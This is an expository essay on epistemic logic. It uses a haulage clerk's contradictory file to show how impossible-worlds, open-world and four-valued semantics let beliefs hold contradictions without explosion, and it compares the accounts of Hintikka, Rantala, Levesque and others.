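# Impossible-worlds semantics for belief: reasoning from contradictory premises without explosion

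## Logical omniscience and explosion in the standard model of belief

Epistemic logic studies knowledge and belief with formal tools. It usually models an agent's beliefs using possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be, where every law of classical logic holds. Jaakko Hintikka set out this method in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, and philosophers, computer scientists and economists have since adopted it. The method heavily idealises agents. An agent in the model believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. If two of its beliefs contradict each other, it believes every sentence in the language. Impossible-worlds semantics avoids both results by also evaluating belief at scenarios where some law of logic fails.

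Contradictory beliefs are common enough for the second result to matter. For example, a haulage clerk might trust a file with three entries: the bridge is open (O); the bridge is not open (not-O); if the bridge is open, lorries may cross (O→L). Nothing in the file bears on whether the town museum is shut (M). A good account of the clerk's reasoning should settle whether the clerk may conclude L, and should not allow the clerk to conclude M.

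### Worlds, accessibility and belief

A model of the standard kind has three parts. There is a set of worlds. There is a valuation, which fixes the atomic sentences (here O, L and M) that are true at each world. And there is an accessibility relation, which links each world w to the worlds that the agent's beliefs at w do not rule out. Truth for compound sentences works classically at every world: not-A is true exactly where A is not true, and "A and B" is true exactly where both are. Hintikka's clause for belief then reads:

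> The agent believes A at w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w.

The clause rests on the idea that to have a belief is to divide the worlds into those that fit it and those that do not. Hintikka held this view for decades. In a 2007 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he described knowledge as "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios" and thought this observation was enough for most of the subject.

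The bridge example has eight worlds, since O, L and M can each be true or false. Each sentence the clerk accepts rules out the worlds where it is false. The arrow is the classical conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so O→L rules out two worlds. The clerk believes whatever is true in all the remaining worlds.

| The clerk accepts | Accessible worlds | Believes L? | Believes M? |
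|---|---|---|---|
| O→L | 6 | no | no |
| not-O, O→L | 4 | no | no |
| O, O→L | 2 | yes | no |
| O, not-O, O→L | 0 | yes, and not-L | yes, and not-M |

The top three rows give the results anyone would want, unlike the last row. Someone who accepts that the bridge is open, and that lorries may cross if it is, believes that lorries may cross and has no view about the museum.

### Closure, logical truths and consistency

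Suppose the agent believes sentences A₁, …, Aₙ, which together entail C. By the clause for belief, A₁, …, Aₙ are all true at every accessible world. Every accessible world is a possible world, and by entailment C is true at every possible world where A₁, …, Aₙ are all true. So C is true at every accessible world, and the agent believes C. The agent's beliefs are therefore closed under logical consequence.

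The agent also believes every logical truth, by the same argument with no premises. A logical truth holds at every possible world, so it holds at every accessible one, regardless of what the agent has thought about.

The standard model guarantees that an agent's beliefs are consistent only if some world is always accessible. If the agent believed both A and not-A, both would be true at that world, and no possible world allows that. Logicians add this assumption either to the model, as a condition on accessibility called seriality, or to the logic, as axiom D, that an agent who believes A does not also believe not-A.

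Closure can also be proved without mentioning worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the proof for knowledge, but it works unchanged for belief. The proof uses the rule that if a sentence is a theorem, so is the statement that the agent believes it. It also uses K, the axiom that an agent who believes both A→C and A also believes C. If A→C is a theorem and the agent believes A, then the agent believes A→C by the rule and therefore believes C by K. K holds in every standard model, whatever its accessibility relation, so avoiding closure requires changing either the worlds or the belief clause.

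Logical omniscience comprises several conditions, some much more objectionable than others. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven. One is that anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B, which few people would dispute. Another is that every agent knows every valid sentence, however long the sentence and however limited the agent's memory and time. Closure under entailment is the strongest condition and implies the other six. Omniscience is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of computer security, where an analyst may want to reason about an attacker who cannot factor a large number. A logically omniscient attacker already knows the factors, so the model leaves out the limitation that keeps the system secure.

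### When no world is accessible

The clerk accepts both O and not-O. No possible world makes both true, so the clerk's set of accessible worlds is empty. Under the belief clause, the clerk believes A if A is true at every accessible world. This condition holds for any A, because there is no accessible world where A is false. The clerk therefore believes L, not-L, M, not-M and everything else. Halpern and Pucella note that in models that permit an empty set of accessible worlds, the agent knows even the sentence "false".

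A model that uses only possible worlds cannot describe the clerk accurately, with or without the consistency condition. The condition excludes the clerk because it rules out any agent who believes both O and not-O. Without the condition, a model can include the clerk, but only as someone who believes everything.

Any two agents with empty accessible sets also have the same beliefs, so the model assigns the same beliefs to a clerk with a muddled file on the bridge and an astronomer with a muddled table of eclipses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes the underlying defect in terms of content. If a proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true, then "swans are blue and not blue" and "Fermat's Last Theorem is false" express the same proposition, the empty set, and anyone who believes one believes the other.

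The argument also runs backwards. Nobody believes every proposition. On the standard model, anyone who believed a necessary falsehood would believe every proposition. So nobody believes a necessary falsehood. The notes *possible world semantics*, which refer readers to the philosopher Scott Soames for the argument in detail, treat this as a problem for the model, and it is hard to see it otherwise: a person who slips in a long multiplication and trusts the answer seems to believe something that could not be true. (Robert Stalnaker has defended the model by holding that such reports sometimes concern what a sentence means, which is a contingent matter.)

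### The proof of explosion

The rule that a contradiction entails every sentence has the Latin name *ex contradictione quodlibet*, and logicians now mostly call it explosion. It is a special case of closure. O and not-O entail M in the classical sense because no possible world makes O and not-O true and M false, there being none that makes O and not-O true in the first place. Closure does the rest. This can look like a quirk of the definition of entailment, a technicality about empty sets. There is, however, a proof that uses only two familiar steps:

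1. O (premise)
2. not-O (premise)
3. O or M (from 1)
4. M (from 2 and 3)

Line 3 follows by *addition*, which lets us infer "A or B" from A, for any sentence B. Line 4 follows by *disjunctive syllogism*, which lets us infer B from "A or B" and not-A. The proof doesn't depend on M being about museums, so any sentence can replace M.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, though it is usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. In the late fifteenth century, the Cologne School resisted it by rejecting disjunctive syllogism, which is an understandable choice. The disjunction in line 3 is supported only by O, yet line 4 uses not-O to set O aside while keeping the disjunction. Disjunctive syllogism is ordinarily safe because the truth of not-O excludes the truth of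 O, so if the disjunction is true, M must make it true. When both O and not-O are premises, we can no longer be sure of this.

The proof of explosion uses only addition and disjunctive syllogism, so it does not depend on full logical omniscience. Someone who believes O and not-O, and whose beliefs are closed under those two rules, believes everything, even if that person has never heard of a tautology. Changing the model so that the agent misses long theorems and distant consequences therefore prevents explosion only if it also blocks one of these two rules.

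### Inconsistent and trivial belief states

A belief state is inconsistent if its contents cannot all be true together, and trivial if it contains every sentence. In classical logic, an inconsistent belief state that is closed under consequence is trivial, by explosion. A logic is paraconsistent if explosion is not valid in it. A belief state closed under such a logic can contain a contradiction and still leave out most sentences.

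The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paraconsistent logic uses Niels Bohr's theory of the atom as an example of reasoning from inconsistent premises without explosion. In that theory, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy. But the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that an electron accelerating in orbit must radiate. Physicists drew some conclusions about electrons from the theory but did not infer whatever they liked, and a description of their reasoning has to reflect that.

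The clerk's situation resembles another of the entry's cases, a database in which typing errors or disagreeing sources have left conflicting records. Cleaning the data first is only a partial remedy, because no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood. Some contradictions may survive and continue to produce spurious answers.

Some inconsistent beliefs may be reasonable. In the paradox of the preface, an author has researched a book with care and believes each of its claims A₁, …, Aₙ. The author also knows that long books contain mistakes, and so believes that A₁, …, Aₙ are not all true. None of these beliefs is the negation of another, but no possible world makes all of them true. The set of accessible worlds is therefore empty once more, and in the standard model the author believes everything. One may reply that the author is very confident of each claim without believing it outright.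 This reply does not apply to the clerk, who accepts two sentences that directly contradict each other.

None of this requires any contradiction to be true. Dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, is a thesis about the world, whereas paraconsistency is a property of an inference relation. The clerk can be sure that one of the two entries is wrong and still need a way to use the file in the meantime. The introduction to *Paraconsistency* observes that telling such a person they are committed to every proposition would be unproductive in most debates.

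The remaining conclusion, L, follows by modus ponens (from A and A→B, infer B) from two entries in the file, both about the bridge. M has no such support. But the clerk also accepts not-O, and as the table shows, someone who accepts only not-O and O→L has no ground for L. Accounts of belief may therefore reasonably differ on whether the clerk should infer L. In classical logic, the clerk's beliefs entail both L and not-L, which gives no guidance about lorries. An account on which nothing follows from anything would exclude M, but it would be just as useless to the clerk.

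### Whether idealisation excuses the model

Hintikka conceded from the start, in his 1962 book, that we cannot infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since the person "may fail to see that p entails q". His first response was to keep the logic but reinterpret its rules as describing which combinations of knowledge and ignorance a person could defend, rather than predicting what people know. If someone could show me, by an argument I would accept, that q follows from what I say I know, then I cannot go on insisting that I don't know whether q.

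Jago argues that this defence fails in both directions. Almost anyone would accept, with little or no argument, that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, but Hintikka's logic does not imply that they know it. The logic does imply that agents know sentences too long for any physical agent to parse, which no argument could bring such an agent to accept. If the defence instead requires only that a logical proof exists, regardless of what the agent would accept, it amounts to the claim that an agent's knowledge includes q whenever q is provable from it, which is what the defence was supposed to justify.

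Idealisation is a much better defence of logical omniscience than of explosion. A model of perfect reasoners, or of what is implicit in someone's beliefs, can be harmless when computing power doesn't matter. A reader with unlimited time and memory would find more of the consequences of a consistent file than the clerk does, and it is reasonable to count those as the clerk's implicit commitments. But given O and not-O, the same reader would suspect an error and check the bridge, not conclude that the museum is shut. If we stipulate that ideal reasoners never have inconsistent beliefs, the model no longer applies to this case.

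Hintikka later took omniscience to be a problem instead, calling it "obviously mistaken" in a 1975 paper (reprinted in Hintikka 1989) and saying that it seemed a grave objection to the whole approach. Jago sets out the problem in that paper as four claims that cannot all be true: (1) an agent knows whatever is true at every accessible world; (2) some agents know a sentence without knowing everything it implies; (3) a sentence is logically true exactly when it is true at every possible world; and (4) every accessible world is logically possible. Hintikka rejected (4), arguing that people who do not work out all the consequences of what they know must reckon with "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". The clerk's two contradictory entries are plainly visible in one file, so this reason for admitting impossible worlds does not obviously extend to them.

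## Impossible worlds and how belief is evaluated at them

Hintikka gave up the claim that every accessible world is logically possible, but he left the clause for belief unchanged. If the clerk has access to a world where the bridge is both open and not open, the set of accessible worlds is no longer empty, and M can be false at a world in it. Whether this helps depends on what such a world is and on how sentences get their truth values there.

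### Four definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four ways philosophers use the term "impossible world". In the broadest sense, an impossible world is a way things could not have been. If Leonardo necessarily painted the Mona Lisa, then a world where someone else painted it is impossible in this sense, even though no law of logic fails there. A second, narrower definition requires some law of logic to fail, so it depends on which logic we take to be correct. A third requires a law of classical logic in particular to fail. The fourth and narrowest requires some sentence and its negation to both hold. A world governed by intuitionistic logic, where "A or not-A" can fail, meets the third definition but not the fourth, because it violates classical logic without containing a contradiction.

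In this report, an "impossible world" is a world that violates classical logic, which is the most useful definition for studying belief. It covers worlds that contain a contradiction, which we need to model the clerk's file. It also covers worlds where some long tautology is not true, which we need to model an agent who has never considered that tautology. Such a world may contain no contradiction.

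### From Kripke to Rantala

Nolan's *Impossibility and Impossible Worlds* traces the device to a 1965 paper by Saul Kripke on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, rather than to work on belief. In most modal logics, if A is valid then so is "necessarily A". This rule fails in two older systems, C. I. Lewis's S2 and S3, and possible worlds alone cannot explain why, since a valid sentence is true at all of them. Kripke therefore added "non-normal" worlds, at which every sentence of the form "necessarily A" is false and every sentence of the form "possibly A" is true. The words "and", "or" and "not" behave classically at these worlds.

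For example, "O or not-O" is true at every world of either kind, so "necessarily, O or not-O" is true at every normal world, which is all that validity requires in these systems. But it is false at non-normal worlds, so "necessarily, necessarily, O or not-O" is false at a normal world with access to a non-normal one. The rule therefore fails, because "necessarily, O or not-O" is valid but not necessarily true at that normal world.

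Kripke introduced non-normal worlds as a technical device. In 1966, Max Cresswell loosened the scheme by letting sentences that begin with "necessarily" or "possibly" take arbitrary truth values at these worlds, as though they were atomic. In 1970, Cresswell used "non-classical" worlds to distinguish beliefs that possible-worlds semantics treats as the same. Edward Zalta reports in *A Classically-Based Theory of Impossible Worlds* (1997) that later writers describe non-normal worlds as worlds where logical theorems may fail.

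Hintikka's 1975 paper built worlds with hidden contradictions using Veikko Rantala's urn models, which treat each "everyone" or "someone" in a sentence as a draw from an urn whose contents can change between draws. Suppose Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself. Then "everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false, because Bob knows only Bob, who does not know Ann. But if Ann has gone from the urn by the third draw, the last "everyone" covers only Bob, and the sentence is true. A reasoner who can handle only two draws would not notice that Ann had gone.

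Urn models can't describe the clerk's beliefs. As Jago points out, every propositional tautology is true in all of them, and agents still believe every propositional consequence of what they believe. The three entries in the file contain no quantifiers, so no urn model makes both O and not-O true. Describing the clerk requires worlds where the connectives can depart from their usual truth conditions, which Rantala allowed in a 1982 paper.

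### Rantala's model

A model of this kind has a set of worlds divided into normal and non-normal ones, an accessibility relation, and a valuation. Normal worlds are the possible worlds of the standard model, where the valuation fixes only the atomic sentences. At a non-normal world the valuation assigns true or false directly to every sentence in the language, however complex. The value of not-A there is independent of the value of A, and the value of "A and B" is independent of the values of A and B. At a normal world w, the clause for belief is Hintikka's:

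> The agent believes A at w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w, whether normal or non-normal.

At a non-normal world, "the agent believes A" receives an arbitrary value like any other sentence. The definition of validity, however, ignores non-normal worlds:

A sentence is valid if and only if it is true at every normal world of every model. Premises entail a conclusion if and only if, in every model, the conclusion is true at every normal world where all the premises are true.

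Without this restriction, no sentence would be valid, because for any sentence, some model contains a non-normal world where it is false. A conclusion would follow only from premises that included it. With the restriction, classical logic holds for everything outside the belief operator. Nolan notes that the restriction has become standard for this reason.

The philosopher Graham Priest calls Rantala's non-normal worlds open worlds, because the only rule of inference guaranteed to hold at them is that a sentence follows from itself. The main argument against keeping a few more rules, such as the rule that a conjunction implies its parts, is that people's beliefs seem to provide counterexamples to every rule. Nolan imagines someone convinced that a god is beyond logic. This person might believe that the god both exists and does not exist, but not believe that the god does not exist. For the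 belief clause to describe such a person, the conjunction must be true at some accessible world where its second half is not.

### A model of the bridge file

Two worlds are enough for the clerk. Let w be a normal world where O and L are true and M is false, so that the bridge is in fact open. Let i be an open world where exactly three sentences are true: O, not-O and O→L. From w, the clerk has access to i and to nothing else. By the belief clause, the clerk believes the three entries in the file and no other sentence, so the clerk does not believe M. Each of the three results that hold for agents in the standard model fails at w:

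| Result in the standard model | At the open world i | At the normal world w |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are closed under entailment | O and O→L are true, L is not | The clerk believes O and O→L without believing L |
| The agent believes every logical truth | "M or not-M" is not true | The clerk does not believe "M or not-M" |
| Beliefs are consistent, if some world is accessible | O and not-O are both true | The clerk believes O and believes not-O |

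The proof of explosion fails at its first inference, from O to "O or M", because "O or M" is not true at i. We could add "O or M" to the sentences true at i and still leave out M. The clerk would then believe "O or M" and not-O without believing M, and the proof would fail at disjunctive syllogism instead.

The model also distinguishes the clerk from the astronomer with the muddled table of eclipses, because the astronomer has access to an open world where different sentences are true.

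However, the clerk in this model does not believe L either. If we want the clerk to conclude that lorries may cross, we can add L to the sentences true at i. If we think the clerk should suspend judgement, we can leave it out. Rantala's semantics permits both models and gives no reason to prefer one, so it can represent whatever the clerk concludes from the file but does not determine what the clerk should conclude.

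### Why the contradiction stays inside the world

If a contradiction is true at some world, it may seem to follow that a contradiction is true. David Lewis, who held that possible worlds are concrete universes like our own, argued in 1986 that this does follow for worlds of that kind. Martin Vacek, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, sets out the argument. For Lewis, "at world w" works like "on the mountain", by restricting attention to a part of everything there is. If it is not raining on the mountain, then it is not the case that on the mountain it is raining. Now suppose that w is a concrete world with a contradictory bridge:

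1. At w, the bridge is open and the bridge is not open.
2. At w the bridge is open, and at w the bridge is not open. (from 1)
3. At w the bridge is open, and it is not the case that at w the bridge is open. (from 2)

Line 3 is an ordinary contradiction, because no "at w" applies to the whole line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rule that leads from line 1 to line 3 the exportation principle. Lewis concluded that there are no concrete impossible worlds.

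The principle fails if a world is a representation, such as a set of sentences. "At i, the bridge is not open" then means that the set i contains the sentence not-O. "It is not the case that at i the bridge is open" means that i lacks the sentence O. A set can contain not-O without lacking O, so line 3 does not follow from line 2. The clerk's file is such a representation. It is a piece of paper with sentences on it, and the paper is not contradictory.

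Likewise, if the clerk believes not-O, it does not follow that the clerk fails to believe O. The same distinction explains why the rule that every sentence follows from itself holds even at open worlds. A set may contain both O and not-O, but it cannot both contain O and lack it.

Treating worlds as representations creates a problem for anyone who wants to use worlds to explain possibility. Some sets of sentences represent possible worlds and others do not, and the natural way to tell them apart is to ask whether the sentences could all be true together, which already assumes a notion of possibility. Lewis raised this objection to theories that build possible worlds out of sentences. It matters much less for a model of belief, which can stipulate which of its worlds are normal. Takashi Yagisawa has still defended concrete impossible worlds, and disputes with Jago whether they can avoid exportation.

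### The meaning of "not"

Robert Stalnaker objects that impossible worlds change the meaning of negation. One of the most basic rules of logic is that not-A is true exactly when A is not true. If O and not-O are both true at i, then "not" seems to express something other than negation at i, and the clerk's supposed contradiction is not a contradiction.

Cresswell accepted something close to this. On his account, the connectives stand for different functions at a non-classical world, so nothing impossible happens there. "O and not-O" can be true in the way that "pigs fly" could be true if people called birds "pigs". Jago argues that this makes the worlds useless for explaining ignorance. First-year logic students can easily tell from a truth table whether a symbol is behaving classically. If non-classical worlds differed from ours only in how people used the connectives, these students could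 rule all of them out and would therefore know every tautology, which they do not.

A better reply keeps the ordinary meaning of "not" and denies that the rule for negation covers impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar answer to Stalnaker, saying that the rule governs truth at the actual world and at every possible world, and that an impossible world is impossible partly because it breaks the rule. The bridge file supports this reply. The clerk has a conflict to sort out between the first and second entries only because "not" has its usual meaning in both the file and the clerk's mind.

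Nolan draws a different challenge from Stalnaker's dialogue. If a theory of belief needs a world where 123 is prime, perhaps we should conclude that 123 could have been prime and that we had been too strict about what is possible. Nolan replies that open worlds, like possible worlds, help to determine what people believe. Unlike possible worlds, they have no bearing on which arguments are valid or on what could have happened, so a contradiction can be thinkable even though it is impossible.

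### Open worlds and lists of sentences

A more damaging objection is that open worlds are an elaborate way of listing what an agent believes. Jago shows how easily the model reduces to such a list. We can collect the sentences true at every world accessible to the clerk. Any set of sentences is the set of truths at some open world, so there is an open world where exactly these sentences are true. If we make it the clerk's only accessible world, the clerk's beliefs stay the same. We can then drop the world and say that the clerk believes A if and only if A belongs to the set. This account no longer uses Hintikka's idea that to have a belief is to divide up a space of scenarios.

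Models that begin with a set of sentences are called syntactic, and some of them explain why the set contains what it does. In a 1986 model by the computer scientist Kurt Konolige, an agent believes whatever it can derive from a starting set using a fixed set of rules, which need not be complete. If the starting set is the clerk's file and the only rule is modus ponens, the clerk believes only O, not-O, O→L and L. The clerk does not believe M, because deriving it requires addition. This model explains why the clerk believes L, whereas we could only stipulate L at the open world i.

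Halpern and Pucella make the comparison precise for four approaches. Two are the syntactic and impossible-worlds models. In the third, awareness models, an agent knows A if A is true at every accessible possible world and the agent is aware of A. In the fourth, algorithmic models, an agent knows A if its algorithm returns "yes" for A. Halpern and Pucella speak of knowledge, but their basic models let an agent "know" falsehoods, so the results apply to belief. Their first theorem, which they credit to earlier work, is that the four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite set of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the description is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences in the set.

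The proof can be followed with the three entries in the file:

- The syntactic model lists the entries as the clerk's beliefs.
- The awareness model gives the clerk no accessible worlds. Every sentence is then trivially true at all of them, and the clerk is aware only of the three entries.
- The algorithmic model answers "yes" to the three entries and to nothing else.
- The impossible-worlds model has one accessible world, where only the three entries are true. This is the model with w and i.

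A second theorem shows that, in all four approaches, a sentence is valid only if it is a propositional tautology when we treat each "the agent knows A" as a new atomic sentence. No principle about knowledge or belief itself is valid, not even the principle that an agent who believes "A and B" believes A. Heinrich Wansing's *A general possible worlds framework for reasoning about knowledge and belief* had already shown that Rantala's semantics can unify several models that avoid parts of omniscience. But a framework general enough to reproduce any set of beliefs can't be used to predict which sets agents will have.

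The equivalence holds only if awareness models can leave an agent with no accessible worlds. If we require every agent to have at least one accessible world, no agent in an awareness model can believe both O and not-O, because that world is possible and they cannot both be true at it. An impossible-worlds model can meet the requirement with i, so the clerk can still believe both. Only the impossible-worlds model can therefore describe the clerk as having a scenario in mind, and this difference matters once we assign probabilities to worlds. If we instead require at least one accessible world to be possible, the impossible-worlds model also rules out the clerk's contradictory beliefs.

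Defenders of open worlds can also point to the accessibility relation, since conditions on it correspond to principles about knowledge in the standard model. For example, if accessibility is transitive, agents who know something know that they know it. Jago answers that a syntactic model can impose such principles directly on its sets. The defense is even weaker in Rantala's model, because "the agent knows A" has an arbitrary truth value at an open world, so transitivity no longer guarantees anything about what agents know of their own knowledge.

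The best defence is that several open worlds together can represent more than a single list can. Halpern and Pucella describe Alice, who does not know whether a large number n is prime. A natural model gives her two accessible worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is composite, although one of them must be impossible. An awareness model could use just the actual world and represent Alice as unaware of the answer, but this would leave out that she takes both answers seriously. Similarly, suppose the clerk has access to i and to another open world where L is true as well as the three entries. The clerk then does not believe L but regards it as a live option, while M is true at neither world. A list of the clerk's beliefs would be the same whether or not L was a live option.

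We could still record the difference with a second list, of the sentences that the clerk regards as live options. So the objection is right about unrestricted open worlds, which store information about an agent without explaining it. Halpern and Pucella draw the practical lesson, for all four approaches, that anyone who uses a list has to explain where it comes from, and anyone who uses impossible worlds has to explain which ones the agent considers and why. They add that researchers have paid much less attention to this than to the metaphysical status of impossible worlds.

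### Compositionality and overfitting

People can understand sentences they have never met before, presumably by working out the meaning from the words and grammar. Most theories of meaning therefore require compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its parts. If the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible worlds where it is true, negation satisfies this principle, because the worlds for not-O are all the worlds outside the set for O. This no longer holds when open worlds are included, because the world i belongs to both the set for O and the set for not-O, and another open world may belong to neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this perhaps the most serious objection to impossible worlds, and one that may be fatal if unanswered.

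The encyclopedia cites only one attempt at an answer, in Francesco Berto and Mark Jago's 2019 book *Impossible Worlds*. They treat worlds as sets of sentences in a "worldmaking" language, and argue that we can recover a sentence's grammar from the set of worlds that gives its meaning. A simplified case shows how this could work. Suppose every set of sentences counts as a world, and the meaning of a sentence O is the set of all worlds that contain O. One of these worlds contains only O, so O is the only sentence they all share. We can therefore compute the meaning of not-O from the meaning of O by recovering the sentence O, putting "not" in front of it, and collecting all the worlds that contain the result.

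So open worlds can save compositionality, at least in the letter, but only because they never give two sentences the same meaning. In a 2020 book on conditionals, Timothy Williamson argues that such a fine-grained notion of meaning is useless because "it filters nothing out". He sees it as an extreme case of overfitting, which in statistics means using a model so flexible that it reproduces the noise in its data. Speakers' judgements about meaning are variable and sometimes inconsistent, and Williamson thinks many of them come from fallible rules of thumb that a theory of meaning should not try to match. He makes a similar argument about conditionals with impossible antecedents. Nolan reports a related worry from Jens Christian Bjerring and Wolfgang Schwarz, that once impossible worlds can distinguish any two sentences, they no longer explain much about what sentences mean.

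Defenders of impossible worlds reply that possible-worlds semantics underfits the data, since it gives every impossible sentence the same meaning. Daniel Rothschild adds that semanticists ordinarily try to account for speakers' judgements about meaning and entailment, so explaining away as many of them as Williamson does would depart from normal practice.

The charge of overfitting seems fair against open worlds as a general theory of meaning, but it has less force against their use in describing belief. The clerk would deny that the file contains anything about the museum, and would happily send a visitor there. A model of belief has to fit this evidence about the clerk's state of mind. To defend the standard model by charging overfitting, one would have to say that the clerk does believe the museum is shut, and that our impression to the contrary comes from an unreliable rule of thumb.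 However, the evidence does not require worlds as disorderly as Rantala's. Four-valued worlds, for example, can make both O and not-O true while leaving M untrue, and they still compute the truth values of "and", "or" and "not" sentences from their parts.

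## Worlds and belief states that keep some logic

To derive M by explosion, the clerk must add "or M" to O, use not-O to eliminate O from "O or M", and draw on two contradictory entries in one piece of reasoning. An account of belief can block M by disallowing any one of these, and the choice affects whether the clerk still reaches L.

### Four-valued worlds

At a four-valued world, an atomic sentence may be true only, false only, both or neither. The logicians J. Michael Dunn and Nuel Belnap developed this idea in the 1970s. Belnap wanted a logic for a computer that answers questions from data supplied by several people. The four values record whether those people have told the computer that a sentence is true, that it is false, both, or neither.

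Since a sentence can be true and false together, each connective needs one condition for truth and another for falsity. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), gives them as follows:

- Not-A is true exactly when A is false, and false exactly when A is true.
- "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true, and false exactly when at least one part is false.
- "A or B" is true exactly when at least one part is true, and false exactly when both parts are false.

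These are the ordinary conditions, written out at greater length than classical logic needs. "Not" swaps true and false, and leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged. For the other two connectives the conditions yield these tables, where "true" and "false" mean true only and false only:

| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
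| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true | true |
| **A both** | true | both | true | both |
| **A neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | both | neither | false |

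Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true (either true only or both true and false) at every four-valued world where all the premises are true. The resulting logic is first-degree entailment.

Now take a world where O is both true and false, and L and M are only false. O and not-O are both true there. So is O→L, if we read it as "not-O or L", because not-O is true. All three entries in the clerk's file are true at this world and M is not, so M does not follow from the file. Unfortunately, L does not follow either. Inferring L from O and "not-O or L" requires disjunctive syllogism, which fails here because O and not-O can both be true.

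Once both O and not-O are accepted, the third entry, about lorries, rules out no further worlds. Three atomic sentences with four possible values each give 64 worlds, and accepting O and not-O leaves the 16 where O is both true and false. Not-O is true at all 16, so "not-O or L" is also true at all of them.

The loss also affects files that contain no contradiction. Suppose the clerk deletes not-O and keeps O and O→L. Both remaining entries are true at the world where O is both true and false and L is false, so that world is still accessible and the clerk does not believe L. The clerk believes only the weaker "(O and not-O) or L".

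We could avoid this by giving the arrow its own clause, on which O→L is true at a world if O is not true there or L is true there. L then follows from the file, but M still does not. Whether the clerk concludes that lorries may cross therefore depends on how we read the third entry as well as on the four values.

With the value "neither", the clerk need not believe every tautology, because "M or not-M" is neither at a world where M is neither. If we forbid this value, as Graham Priest does in his logic of paradox, the clerk believes "M or not-M". Explosion and disjunctive syllogism still fail, as Lewis notes, because their failure depends only on the value "both".

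### Explicit and implicit belief

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) used four-valued worlds to separate what an agent actually holds from what follows from it. An agent explicitly believes A if A is true at every accessible four-valued world. The agent implicitly believes A if A is true at every possible world that agrees with some accessible four-valued world on everything that is true or false there. Implicit beliefs are closed under classical logic, but explicit beliefs are closed only under first-degree entailment.

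The division between implicit and explicit belief is sensible for the consistent file containing O and O→L, where the clerk believes L implicitly but not explicitly. It is less helpful for the full file, because no possible world agrees with a world where O is both true and false. The clerk therefore implicitly believes every sentence, including M. In Levesque's logic, only explicit beliefs avoid explosion.

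The logic was also meant to be easier to compute with. No known method for deciding classical entailment between propositional sentences is fast in every case. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, by Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque, gives conditions under which there is a fast method for explicit belief. The sentences must be propositional, so they cannot contain "every" or "some", and either the query must be in conjunctive normal form or the stored information must be in disjunctive normal form. A sentence in conjunctive normal form is a conjunction of clauses, each of which is a disjunction of atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences. A sentence in disjunctive normal form is a disjunction of conjunctions of atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences.

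When the file and the query are both in conjunctive normal form, the agent explicitly believes the query if each clause of the query contains every part of some clause in the file. Checking this takes time at most proportional to the length of the file times the length of the query. The clauses in the bridge file are O, not-O and "not-O or L". The query "O or M" passes, because it contains O. The queries L and M both fail, because no clause in the file consists of L alone or M alone.

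Liu and colleagues argue that this logic is too strong in some cases and too weak in others. It agrees exactly with classical logic where no negations occur, so it can require an agent to solve puzzles. They give two lists of eight disjunctions about which things have property P and which have property Q. Only one list entails that something has both properties, and finding out which takes a laborious search through cases. An agent with Levesque's explicit beliefs would have to know the answer, yet the same agent cannot infer L from O and O→L.

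Liu and colleagues propose a logic with the opposite strengths. It limits how many times an agent may split a problem into cases, and it closes the agent's basic beliefs under unit propagation, which deletes part of a disjunction when the agent believes the negation of that part. The clerk can now infer L. But unit propagation also reduces O and not-O to an empty clause, which represents a contradiction, and in this logic anyone who believes the empty clause also believes M. We should expect this from the proof of explosion, because the logic restores disjunctive syllogism for simple cases and keeps addition.

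### Omniscience in a weaker logic

The closure argument for the standard model also works for four-valued worlds, with first-degree entailment in place of classical logic. The clerk therefore believes everything that follows from the file in this weaker logic. This includes "O or M", the same sentence with any number of further disjuncts, and O with a thousand pairs of negation signs in front of it.

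Silva (2024), in *Question-relative knowledge for minimally rational agents*, sets out an objection that draws on Priest, Berto and Jago. The argument for open worlds is that people's beliefs provide counterexamples to every rule. It applies to weak logics too, because people miss consequences in them just as they do in classical logic. On this view, only open worlds avoid omniscience altogether.

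The argument shows that a theory covering every possible failure of inference needs some open worlds, but not that the clerk's accessible worlds are open. A clerk who reliably handles "and" and "or" may be better described without open worlds.

It also assumes that a believer could fail to follow any rule, however simple, which is disputed. Jago treats all trivial inferences alike, so that failing to infer "O or M" from O is as serious a lapse as failing to infer O from "O and M". Silva replies that the first inference, called addition, can introduce a concept the agent lacks, whereas nobody can grasp "O and M" without grasping O. This seems right, and it makes addition a much better candidate for restriction than the conjunction rule.

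### Keeping contradictory claims apart

Another way to block M is to stop the clerk from combining O with not-O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trial where witnesses contradict each other. We may draw conclusions from what each witness says, but we should not join statements from different witnesses into one set of premises. These accounts are non-adjunctive, meaning A and B can both hold without "A and B" holding.

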